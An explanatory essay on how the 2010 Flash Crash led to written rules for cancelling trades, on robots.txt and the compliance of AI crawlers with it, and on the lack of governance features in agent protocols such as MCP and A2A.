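The main account comes from the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures. In the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the trouble starts with a mutual fund company that wanted protection against falling prices. At 2:32 pm, it set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Then:

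1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began selling too.
2. Few others wanted to buy, so these programs traded largely with each other. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
3. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling more.
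4. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price then began to recover.

The fund's program treated high volume as a sign of many willing buyers, but much of that volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The trigger for the crash is still in dispute. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing.

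### Why some shares sold for a penny

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Prices were moving so fast that the trading programs of many market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, had paused automatically. Their staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told the CFTC and SEC that they worried about faulty price data, their losses and whether their systems could cope. They also worried that exchanges would cancel some of their trades but not the ones that offset them. Some firms offered worse prices and others withdrew completely.

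Many sellers had set no minimum price. A market order sells at the best price available, however low, and a stop-loss order usually becomes a market order once the price falls to a set level. When the serious offers to buy ran out, these orders reached stub quotes, which were offers at prices such as a penny that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the best offer to buy shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Shares in the auction house Sotheby's sold for almost $100,000 each because stub quotes exist on the selling side too.

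The exchanges also responded to the fall differently. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, but other exchanges carried on, so sellers could send their orders there. Some people thought the slowdowns had driven buyers away, while others thought they had attracted them. The slowdowns can't be the whole explanation, because nearly 83% of the securities in which exchanges later cancelled trades didn't trade on the NYSE at all.

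### How the exchanges arrived at 60%

In October 2009, before the Flash Crash, the SEC approved the first consistent standard across stock exchanges for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades (SEC, 2009). An exchange could consider cancelling a trade only if its price was far enough from the last sale. Finextra's *SEC approves new rules to deal with erroneous trades* gives the thresholds as 10% for shares under $25, 5% for those between $25 and $50, and 3% above that. Exchanges still had to decide whether to cancel a trade that qualified, and in a market-wide event they could choose a different threshold.

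As the markets closed on 6 May, officials from the exchanges "worked out a common standard", according to then SEC chair Mary Schapiro's (2010) *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. They decided to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60% above or below the last price at or before 2:40. Nasdaq announced that it was acting "on its own motion" under an existing rule, according to InvestmentNews' *No tech or system failures associated with yesterday's decline*. The exchanges therefore had a residual control right, and traders had agreed to the exchanges' rules in order to trade there.

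The preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC calls the 60% threshold "relatively high" and says that exchanges typically used 10% to 20% when an error affected only one or a few securities. For a share that traded at $40 before the crash, the 60% threshold put the cutoff for cancelling trades at $16, rather than the $32 to $36 that the usual thresholds would have given.

Schapiro initially counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. A week later, the count in the preliminary report was 326 securities, with 20,761 cancelled trades. Of these securities, 227 were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of assets but trade like a single share. Nasdaq made 59% of the cancellations and the NYSE made none. About one in 400 trades during the 20 minutes was cancelled.

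The 60% rule doesn't account for every cancellation. Of the cancelled trades, 2,510 occurred outside the 20-minute window, and about 1,160, nearly all after 3:00 pm, were less than 60% away from the 2:40 price. Some of these were probably ordinary errors. But in the preceding weeks the exchanges had cancelled an average of only about 118 trades, presumably per day, so errors are unlikely to explain most of them.

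### What the line did to one trader

Suppose a share stood at 40 at 2:40 pm. During the crash, a trader bought it at 15.90 and resold it at 30, for a gain of 14.10. That evening, the exchanges canceled the purchase because 15.90 was more than 60% below 40, but let the sale at 30 stand. The trader had now sold a share it didn't own. The price had returned to 40, so the trader had to pay 40 to replace the share and lost 10. If it had bought at 16.10, both trades would have stood and it would have gained 13.90.

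The result depends on where the exchanges draw the line, which the trader couldn't know when it bought.

| Trades cancelled | Purchase at 15.90 | Sale at 30 | Trader's result per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stands | Stands | Gains 14.10 |
| 60% or more below 40 (16 or less) | Cancelled | Stands | Loses 10 |
| 30% or more below 40 (28 or less) | Cancelled | Stands | Loses 10 |
| 20% or more below 40 (32 or less) | Cancelled | Cancelled | 0 |

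The sellers' results were just as uneven. An investor whose stop-loss order sold a share at 15.90 got it back, but one who sold at 16.10 received only 16.10 for a share that was worth 40 again. In ETFs alone, the ruling left in place 1,148 trades at prices 50% to 60% below the 2:40 price. The sellers in those trades received about $7.7 million for holdings that had been worth between $15 million and $19 million a few minutes earlier.

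### Why uncertainty keeps buyers away

In their final report, the CFTC and SEC concluded that uncertainty about when exchanges will cancel trades can affect traders' willingness to offer to buy and sell. Many of the firms they interviewed complained that the exchanges had cancelled only trades more than 60% away from the reference price, and that the process was not transparent. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* makes the same point about firms that buy into a falling market, which help to stop the fall but risk having their purchases cancelled days later.

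This risk matters most to market makers, who earn a little on each of many trades. The bargain hunter in the example stood to gain 14.10 or lose 10, so the trade was profitable on average unless the chance of having only the purchase cancelled was above 58%. A market maker that buys at 15.50 and resells at 16.50 gains 1 if both trades stand. If only the purchase is cancelled, it must pay 40 to replace a share it sold for 16.50, a loss of 23.50. It should stay out if it thinks the chance of that is above about 4%. The firms that normally do much of the buying therefore have the strongest reason to leave, and their absence makes extreme prices more likely.

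The calculation shows that firms had an incentive to withdraw, but not how much of the withdrawal it caused. Firms gave several reasons for leaving, and a firm that suspects its price data are wrong would stop trading even if it knew which trades would stand.

### From discretion to written rules

The cancellations "left few satisfied" with the rules adopted seven months earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Regulators and exchanges then replaced, in stages, much of the discretion those rules allowed.

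The first measure was a circuit breaker for individual shares. In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial in which every exchange would pause trading in an S&P 500 share if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. This fixed the problem of one exchange slowing down while others carried on. But the breaker reacted only after a trade took place. Within days, erroneous trades at about twice the market price triggered a pause in Washington Post shares, and the exchange still had to cancel those trades.

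In September, the exchanges changed their rules on erroneous trades to "curtail their discretion", as an SEC order put it. Where no circuit breaker applied, the new rules approved by the SEC (2010) set the threshold for cancelling trades at 10% for events involving five to 20 securities and at 30% for larger ones. Judging by the preliminary report's figures, the exchanges would have cancelled about 4,300 more of the ETF trades made on 6 May if they had used the 30% threshold.

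A fixed cutoff lets the trader in the example know in advance that a purchase at 15.90 will be canceled. It also gives everyone a reason not to buy below 28, although buyers at 27 might stop the price from falling to a penny. Stub quotes were easier to deal with, and the SEC banned them that November.

Limit up-limit down, which the SEC approved as a trial in 2012, prevents extreme trades instead of cancelling them. It works as follows during the regular trading day:

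1. A reference price is calculated for each share, normally its average price over the previous five minutes.
2. Exchanges must prevent trades outside a band around that price. For most large companies' shares the band is 5% either way, so a share with a reference price of 40 can trade only between 38 and 42.
3. If trading stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share must declare a pause, usually of five minutes.
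4. The listing exchange then reopens trading with an auction.

A share can still lose most of its value under this system, but it can't do so in seven seconds. Since 2022, exchanges have also generally stopped reviewing regular-hours trades made inside the bands, so a buyer at 38.50 can be fairly sure of keeping the share.

The rule for halting the whole market changed too. The Dow Jones index fell by as much as 9.16% on 6 May, which Schapiro told Congress was too little to trigger a halt. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has been enough. That index fell by about 8.5% on 6 May, so the present rule would have stopped trading.

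### The gaps that remain

On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening, and the limit up-limit down rule caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, with most of the pauses in ETFs. A market maker works out what an ETF is worth from the prices of its holdings, and reduces its risk by trading them. That morning, many of those holdings had not opened or were paused, so market makers offered less for the ETFs or stopped bidding. Some ETFs fell much further than their holdings and then hit their own price bands. The rule handled each security separately, although an ETF's price depended on market makers being able to trade its holdings. An amendment approved in 2017 made other exchanges wait for the listing exchange to reopen a share before they resumed trading in it.

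The bands can also be wrong, and traders then still depend partly on an exchange's ruling after the fact. In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the bands let Berkshire Hathaway shares, which had been trading above $600,000, sell for about $185. The NYSE cancelled those trades but refused to cancel purchases made when trading resumed, at prices up to about $742,000. Interactive Brokers reported losses of about $48 million after taking over many of its customers' trades.

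The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the daytime price bands. The exchanges run the plan, so this is partly a review of their own work. The larger gap in 2026 is at night, because several exchanges have permission to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), temporary bands will apply from 9 pm to 4 am, with a planned start date of 6 December 2026. For most shares, the lower limit will be 20% below the official close or the last trade before 7:45 pm, whichever is lower, and the upper limit will be 20% above whichever is higher.

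Suppose a share closes at 40 and rises to 44 by 7:45 pm. It can then trade overnight between 32 and 52.80. If bad news at 1 am convinces everyone that it is worth 25, nobody will want to pay even 32, the lowest price allowed. During the day this would trigger an automatic pause, but at night the listing exchange decides whether to halt trading, and a halt lasts for the rest of the overnight session. The overnight price bands end at 4 am so that prices can respond to company announcements, and the daytime bands don't start until 9:30 am.

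The exchanges have thus kept some discretion over when to stop trading, rather than which trades to cancel, during the hours with the fewest buyers. They plan to study the first months of overnight trading and then propose a permanent rule.

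## How robots.txt filled a gap and AI crawlers reopened it

The early web had no body like a stock exchange, which could cancel trades because every trader had accepted its rules. Anyone could write a crawler, a program that fetches pages by following links from one to the next. In 1994, no rule settled which pages a crawler could visit. Site owners and crawler authors filled the gap with a text file called robots.txt, which crawlers obeyed voluntarily. This worked well until AI companies began sending crawlers for purposes that the file couldn't express.

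### How the convention began

The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes crawlers that swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others got stuck in endless computer-generated pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote. In *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Google's Gary Illyes says Martijn Koster had the idea for robots.txt after crawlers overwhelmed his website.

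An owner puts the file at the top level of the site, and crawlers read it before fetching anything else. Koster (1996) explained in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* that the design ruled out changes to existing browsers or servers. A crawler needs only one extra download to learn a site's rules.

Koster posted a first version of robots.txt in 1993. On 30 June 1994, most crawler authors on a mailing list agreed on a revised one. No standards body backed it, and Koster warned readers that nobody enforced it. But three days after the agreement, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most crawlers then in operation already used it or soon would.

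The agreement settled only the file's name and format. Each owner still wrote the rules for their own server, where they already had authority. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, gave one another permission to enter someone else's systems.

### How a crawler reads the file

A newspaper might publish this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/weather/

User-agent: TrainBot
Disallow: /
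```

The current procedure comes from Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, published in 2022. A crawler called SearchBot would use the file as follows:

1. It looks for a group of rules under its own name. There is none, so it uses the group marked with an asterisk.
2. It wants a page in /drafts/weather/. Both rules match, and the longer one wins, so it may fetch the page.
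3. It wants a page in /drafts/budget/. Only the "Disallow" rule matches, so it leaves the page alone.
4. It wants a page in /news/. No rule matches, so it may fetch the page.

TrainBot has its own group, which bars it from the whole site. A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. If the newspaper changed TrainBot's rule to "Disallow: /archive/", TrainBot could therefore read the drafts, which the owner may not have intended.

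The standard also contains two default rules. A crawler may treat a missing robots.txt file as permission to visit the whole site, which suited most sites as long as they wanted people to find them. If the server has broken down and can't deliver the file, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits.

### Why search engines obeyed

Many of the pages that robots.txt put off limits were duplicates, temporary files or endless generated pages, so search engines saved time by skipping them. Sites had less server load and still got visitors from search engines. An owner could also block a crawler that ignored the file, and the search engine would then lose the pages it did want.

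The file's name and format form a convention in Lewis's sense, because site owners have no reason to write the file unless crawlers read it, and crawler operators have no reason to look for it unless site owners write it. Obeying a "Disallow" line is different, because an operator who wants a forbidden page can gain by fetching it even when all other crawlers obey. The convention lasted partly because search engines seldom had much to gain by disobeying.

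Suppose that serving a page to a crawler costs a site 0.01 cents and that each visitor earns it 2 cents from advertising. The site covers its costs if the crawler sends at least one visitor for every 200 pages it takes. In June 2025, the network company Cloudflare estimated that Google crawled 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. With the invented figures above, a site would gain from Google's crawler and lose from the other two. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, and its estimates can miss visitors who arrive from an app, so the real gap may be smaller. It would have to be much smaller for the other two crawlers to send enough visitors to cover the site's costs.

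The IETF made the convention a formal standard in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Koster and his three co-authors still described the rules as requests and wrote that they "are not a form of access authorization". The standard helped programmers handle errors and conflicting lines, but it hardly changed what site owners could ask for.

### What the file can't express

A site owner can use robots.txt to specify crawlers and pages, but not how the pages may be used. In Search Engine Journal's *Google's Illyes*, Illyes explains that the file expresses the owner's preference about access and "doesn't dictate what a system does with the data." If one crawler collects pages for both a search index and a training set, the owner has to accept both uses or refuse both.

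Companies have worked around this with extra names. Since 2023, a site has been able to disallow "Google-Extended", which isn't a crawler. Google's usual crawlers still fetch the site's pages, but Google doesn't train future Gemini models on them. Site owners have to know the name each company chose, and a crawler they have never heard of falls under the asterisk group.

Web archives have a different purpose from both search engines and training crawlers. In 2017, the Internet Archive, which preserves old versions of web pages, announced that it was moving away from obeying robots.txt because site owners wrote the files with search engines in mind.

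The format also has no way to state a price, and it is unclear whether it applies to an agent that opens a few pages at a user's request. Koster and colleagues define crawlers as "automated clients" and give the example of a search engine following links. An agent that buys a pair of shoes is automated, but it visits a site much as a customer's browser would. This is what Moor called a conceptual vacuum. Someone has to decide what the agent is before they can say which rule covers it.

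### How often AI crawlers comply

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), researchers changed the robots.txt files on their institution's websites and used 40 days of server logs to see how 130 self-identified bots responded. They tried three sets of instructions, the mildest asking bots to slow down and the strictest banning them from the whole site. Bots complied less as the instructions became stricter. Search engine optimisation crawlers, which help companies rank higher in search results, complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers.

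But the AI search crawlers rarely fetched robots.txt at all. A bot that visits only once an hour will satisfy a request to slow down even if it never reads the request, so some of the measured compliance may be accidental. Operators' stated policies didn't reliably predict what their bots did. The researchers list PerplexityBot among the bots whose operators said they would not respect the file, but its compliance was fairly high. BrightEdge said its bot respected the file, but the bot often didn't.

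Server logs also can't confirm who is visiting. A scraper that presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser isn't counted among the self-identified bots, so compliance looks better than it is. An impostor that calls itself GPTBot makes OpenAI's compliance look worse. Earlier research summarised in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) attributes some apparent violations by AI bots to such impostors.

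TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. Because this is a share of requests rather than companies, a few bots could account for much of the rise.

In August 2025, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to bar all bots from them, and asked Perplexity's AI search service about their contents. According to Cloudflare, Perplexity still gave details from the sites, and when Cloudflare blocked its declared crawler, requests came instead from a bot posing as Chrome on a Mac. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's, and that fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling. If the second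 claim is right, robots.txt didn't apply to those fetches.

Full compliance with robots.txt may also leave AI developers with a less reliable selection of news. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

### Two years of talks at the IETF

In January 2025, the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences (AIPREF) to agree on how site owners could state what AI companies may do with their sites' content. Its task never included enforcement. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the group expected to deliver its specifications by September. It asked members for final comments that month, but the response was not what it expected.

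Notes from the IETF AIPREF Working Group describe the group as "back to square one" after this failed last call. Members disagreed about every proposed category, including "Foundation Model Production", "AI Output" and "Search". But they agreed that "Search" should no longer be part of "AI Output", presumably because a site that refused AI-written answers might otherwise disappear from ordinary search results.

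By March 2026, the IETF AIPREF Working Group was cutting contentious terms to reach a minimal version. Illyes and Martin Thomson of Mozilla had also drafted a new robots.txt line, "Content-Usage", that would let a site allow crawling but refuse training. The group had planned to submit that draft for approval in August. In September, the IETF vocabulary draft still carried a notice that it did not reflect the group's consensus.

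In 1994, the crawler authors only had to agree on how a site would tell crawlers to keep out, while AIPREF members had to agree on what counts as training, search or an AI answer, and each of those definitions affects somebody's business.

### The companies' own opt-out

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared signal that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted to the IETF the same day. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* gives Kelley's example, which refuses training on everything except a folder of press material:

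```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The robots.txt format hasn't changed, but the name on the top line now identifies a purpose instead of a crawler. Training here means using content to change a generative model's learned parameters. It doesn't include grounding, in which a company gives a finished model a web page to help it answer a question.

A robots.txt group that uses an asterisk to address all crawlers doesn't count as a refusal, so a site that already bars all crawlers this way has expressed no preference about training. Companies may also give their own signals priority over the shared one, and private licences can override the shared signal, according to *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI* (2026). TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reports that the signal doesn't affect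 content that companies have already collected. The companies also plan to apply the signal in different ways.

| Company | When it plans to honour the signal | How it fits with other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has begun work | Rules for its three existing crawlers stay in force |
| OpenAI | In the coming months | No stated answer if the signal conflicts with a rule for its GPTBot crawler |
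| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Each page has a separate grounding setting, which allows grounding by default |
| Google | Early 2027 | A refusal also stops grounding in the Gemini app, unless the site has its own rule for Google-Extended |

A newspaper currently can't tell Google that Gemini may cite its articles but not train on them. It can tell Microsoft this through a new setting, but after 1 March 2027 Microsoft will stop treating the older tags that some sites use to restrict AI as training or grounding preferences. Sites that want to stay out of grounding, the use of their pages to support AI answers, need to use the new setting or record a temporary preference. Otherwise, grounding will be allowed.

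In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, accuses the companies of using their collective weight to make an unreviewed draft the de facto standard, and says the draft falls far short of what content owners need. The 1994 agreement also lacked official approval and came mostly from the people who ran the crawlers. But site owners then had little reason to want different terms, whereas many publishers now want to be paid.

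Kelley's draft expires in May 2027 unless someone renews it. Google presents its support as a step towards a formal standard, and the shared signal is easier for site owners to use than a growing list of company names. The default still favours AI companies. If it forbade training unless a site agreed, those companies, which already know what they want, would have to approach the owners. Under the chosen default, someone with a small blog has to find out that the signal exists in order to refuse.

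### Barriers and price lists

Some sites have stopped relying on requests. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing a payment scheme called Pay Per Crawl:

1. A crawler asks for a page.
2. Cloudflare refuses and replies with a price, using "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers had reserved decades earlier and hardly anyone had used.
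3. The crawler asks again and states that it accepts the price.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the crawler's operator and pays the site.

Cloudflare has to know whom to charge, so crawlers identify themselves with a cryptographic signature. Like the signatures on OpenAI's repository board, it proves who holds a key, but here the key also belongs to a registered company that Cloudflare can bill.

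The scheme charges for a visit, however the page is used afterwards. In September 2025, a group of publishers and technology companies proposed a more flexible system, Really Simple Licensing (RSL). A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a second file containing its licence terms. It can offer its content free with attribution, for a subscription, or for a fee each time a crawler takes a page or an AI system uses it in an answer. A non-profit, the RSL Collective, is meant to negotiate for many sites at once, as music rights societies do for songwriters.

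RFC 9309 lets crawlers interpret lines outside the standard, but nothing obliges them to read the extra line, and Google ignores all but four kinds of line. A crawler can therefore ignore an RSL licence unless a company such as Cloudflare blocks crawlers that haven't accepted it. Payments per answer are even harder to enforce because the site can't see what happens inside the AI company's systems, so the use of the page isn't "verifiable", in the language of contracts.

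### Whether ignoring the file is illegal

US courts have given robots.txt little legal force of its own. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed a technical protection by ignoring the file. He compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. The ruling concerned one provision of copyright law, and Ziff Davis could still pursue its claim that OpenAI had copied its articles unlawfully.

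A site owner may also have other legal grounds for stopping a crawler. In 2000, a California court ordered the auction search site Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay without permission. Bidder's Edge had ignored eBay's robots.txt file, but the order rested on its use of eBay's servers, which the court treated as a kind of trespass.

European law gives a written refusal more weight. A 2019 directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use appropriately, such as in a machine-readable format for online content. In December 2025, an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION, a group that compiles training data. The court ruled this way partly because the picture agency had written its ban on automated downloads in ordinary language that machines of the time couldn't be expected to follow.

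The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign its copyright chapter to follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Google describes the shared signal as consistent with the code, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. Following robots.txt, which began as a request, is now part of how some companies show that they comply with European law.

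### Whether a shopping agent is a crawler

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it didn't allow the company's AI products in its store, and later sued.

Robots.txt depends on visitors saying who they are, and the dispute is about that kind of disclosure, though not about a robots.txt file itself. Browsers and crawlers normally identify themselves in a short text called a user-agent string. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the assistant was active so that Amazon could block it, but Perplexity chose not to disclose this.

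A federal judge barred the assistant from customers' password-protected accounts in March 2026, finding that Perplexity had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Higher judges put the order on hold, and in August an appeals court overturned it. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned as follows:

- The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool and can't be the offender.
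- Perplexity could be, if it used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. But its own servers never contacted Amazon's. Only the browser on the user's machine did.
- The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.
- If the statute is ambiguous, courts must read it narrowly because it also creates crimes. Amazon's reading could make criminals of customers who used the assistant.

Perplexity had compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without Apple itself visiting the shop. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click. The court found neither side's precedents a close match. Judge Smith wrote that the ruling created no general regime for AI agents, that other facts might show Perplexity controlled the assistant closely enough to be liable, and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's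 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the decision in place in September.

Amazon turned to contract law that month. It amended its complaint against Perplexity and blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted as Amazon customers. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use login details without seeing them. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the new case against Perplexity but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

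Contract terms suit agents better than hacking law does, because Amazon can use them to state exactly what it permits. But they most clearly bind Amazon's own customers, whom it has little wish to punish.

AI companies disagree on whether robots.txt covers this kind of visit. Anthropic says sites can use the file to control Claude-User, which fetches pages at a user's request. Google says its equivalent programs generally ignore the file because a person asked for the page. Each position has an awkward consequence. If the file binds every user's agent, a site can decide what software its visitors may use to read a public page. But if user agents are exempt, any company can avoid the file by waiting for a user to ask a question and then sending a program to collect the answer.

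### Who can afford to hold out

Amazon says that services that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Perplexity says the dispute is about users' right to choose their own AI. In response to the lawsuit, it also suggested that Amazon had a commercial motive, because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both companies may have commercial motives, since Amazon has launched its own agents and Perplexity wants access to a shop it didn't build.

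Amazon can keep blocking agents because its customers are unlikely to leave over one blocked assistant, and because they must log in, which gives it a chance to detect agents. A small shop may need any sales that agents bring. Publishers' bargaining power also varies. Reddit has a vast archive of conversations that nobody else has, and in 2024 it licensed the archive to Google for a reported $60 million a year. A site with ordinary recipes has many substitutes, so a developer loses almost nothing if the site refuses. Publishers also bargain after paying for the work, like the owner who has already refitted her robots, and a developer may have copied their older articles years ago.

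Cloudflare has more leverage over AI developers than any single site it protects because it can refuse crawlers on behalf of millions of site owners at once, and developers can't replace that much of the web. This position also makes Cloudflare a powerful intermediary with its own interest in charging for access.

Google has a different advantage in that few sites can do without its search crawler, so until 2026 they had little control over the AI answers that Google shows above its search results. Google has offered a separate opt-out from those answers worldwide since August, but a site that uses it may lose readers to rivals that stay in.

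Researchers, archives and ordinary users have the least leverage, because they have no content to withhold and little money to offer. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking law, and Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also filed a brief. Their concern extends beyond shopping, because a law that let site owners forbid any software they dislike would also cover tools that people use to study those sites. The court's ruling gives some protection against that, but it doesn't help an archive when a barrier meant to keep out AI companies also blocks the archive's crawler.

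## What agent protocols leave out about group decisions

Websites can use robots.txt to do little more than ask crawlers to leave certain pages alone. Newer protocols let agents find each other, hand over work and return results. But the main ones give a group of agents no standard way to vote on a rule or record an objection.

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, share a delivery dock. Each has an agent that books half-hour slots for its trucks, and a booking agent keeps the calendar. Existing protocols can handle an ordinary booking from start to finish, but they help much less when two trucks claim the same slot.

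### One booking from request to result

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 to standardise how an agent uses outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a database. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let one agent hand work to another. The agents can belong to different companies, and neither has to reveal its tools, memory or plans. IBM Research had launched a similar standard, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), in March 2025. In August 2025, Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that ACP was merging into A2A.

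The two surviving protocols are popular. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reports that its main programming kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), more than 150 organisations support A2A.

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces A2A to four objects: the Agent Card, which describes an agent, the task, the message, and the artifact, which is whatever the task produces. If Cedar's agent wants the 11:00 slot, the booking could go like this:

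1. Cedar's agent downloads the booking agent's Agent Card from a fixed web address. The card lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
2. Cedar's agent sends an A2A message asking for 11:00. The booking agent opens a task, gives it an ID and marks it "working".
3. The booking agent uses MCP to call the calendar's reservation tool. The tool replies that someone must first accept a $25 fee.
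4. The booking agent marks the A2A task "input required" and passes the question on. Cedar's agent asks a person, or accepts the fee itself if it has permission.
5. Cedar's agent sends its answer with the task's ID, and the booking agent repeats the calendar call with the answer attached.
6. The calendar confirms the slot. The booking agent returns the confirmation as an artifact and marks the task "completed".

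The task could also have ended as failed, cancelled or rejected (declined by the agent). ACP worked in much the same way, but used the term "run" for a task and "await" for a pause for information.

### Six requirements for a group

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether protocols like these could support agents that have to make a decision together. They derived six requirements from political theory, parliamentary procedure, research on multi-agent systems and on commons, and regulations such as the EU AI Act. For example, parliamentary procedure has rules on quorums and recorded dissent, and the regulations call for human oversight and accountability.

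They then rated MCP, A2A, ACP and two other protocols: the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. None of the five fully met any requirement.

| Requirement | What the protocol would have to define | Partly met by |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | How agents join a group, leave it and get roles | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
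| Deliberation | How agents take turns, challenge claims and reply | ACP |
| Voting | How to combine preferences, with a quorum and rounds | None |
| Dissent | How the final decision keeps minority positions on record | None |
| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | None |
| Audit | How to log events so that tampering shows and others can reconstruct the decision | MCP, ERC-8004 |

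A partial rating can mean very little. For example, an Agent Card shows that an agent exists and what it can do, but nobody has to admit that agent to a group.

Kang and Diponegoro argue that the six requirements are necessary and sufficient for governance, but both claims look too strong. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges decided which trades to cancel without holding a vote among traders, so a group can sometimes do without most of the requirements. The list also has no separate requirement for appeals or enforcement. Kang and Diponegoro treat enforcement as part of deliberation and voting, but an agent can lose a vote and then ignore the result.

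### Checking the ratings

The findings on voting and dissent seem right. Ghumare's guide to the current version of A2A and the notes on MCP's July 2026 release describe no message for either. Several other ratings are outdated or questionable.

ACP is the only protocol with any credit for deliberation, and without it the deliberation row would be empty too. It gets that credit because Kang and Diponegoro say it has message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. But the overview of core concepts in the project's own repository, BeeAI's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, lists none of these. The project archived that repository ten months before the analysis's cut-off of June 2026.

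MCP received a partial rating for audit because its sessions kept track of a connection and its tools returned structured results. The July release removed sessions and deprecated MCP's logging feature. Tools still return structured results, but an application that needs to remember earlier calls now has to do so itself.

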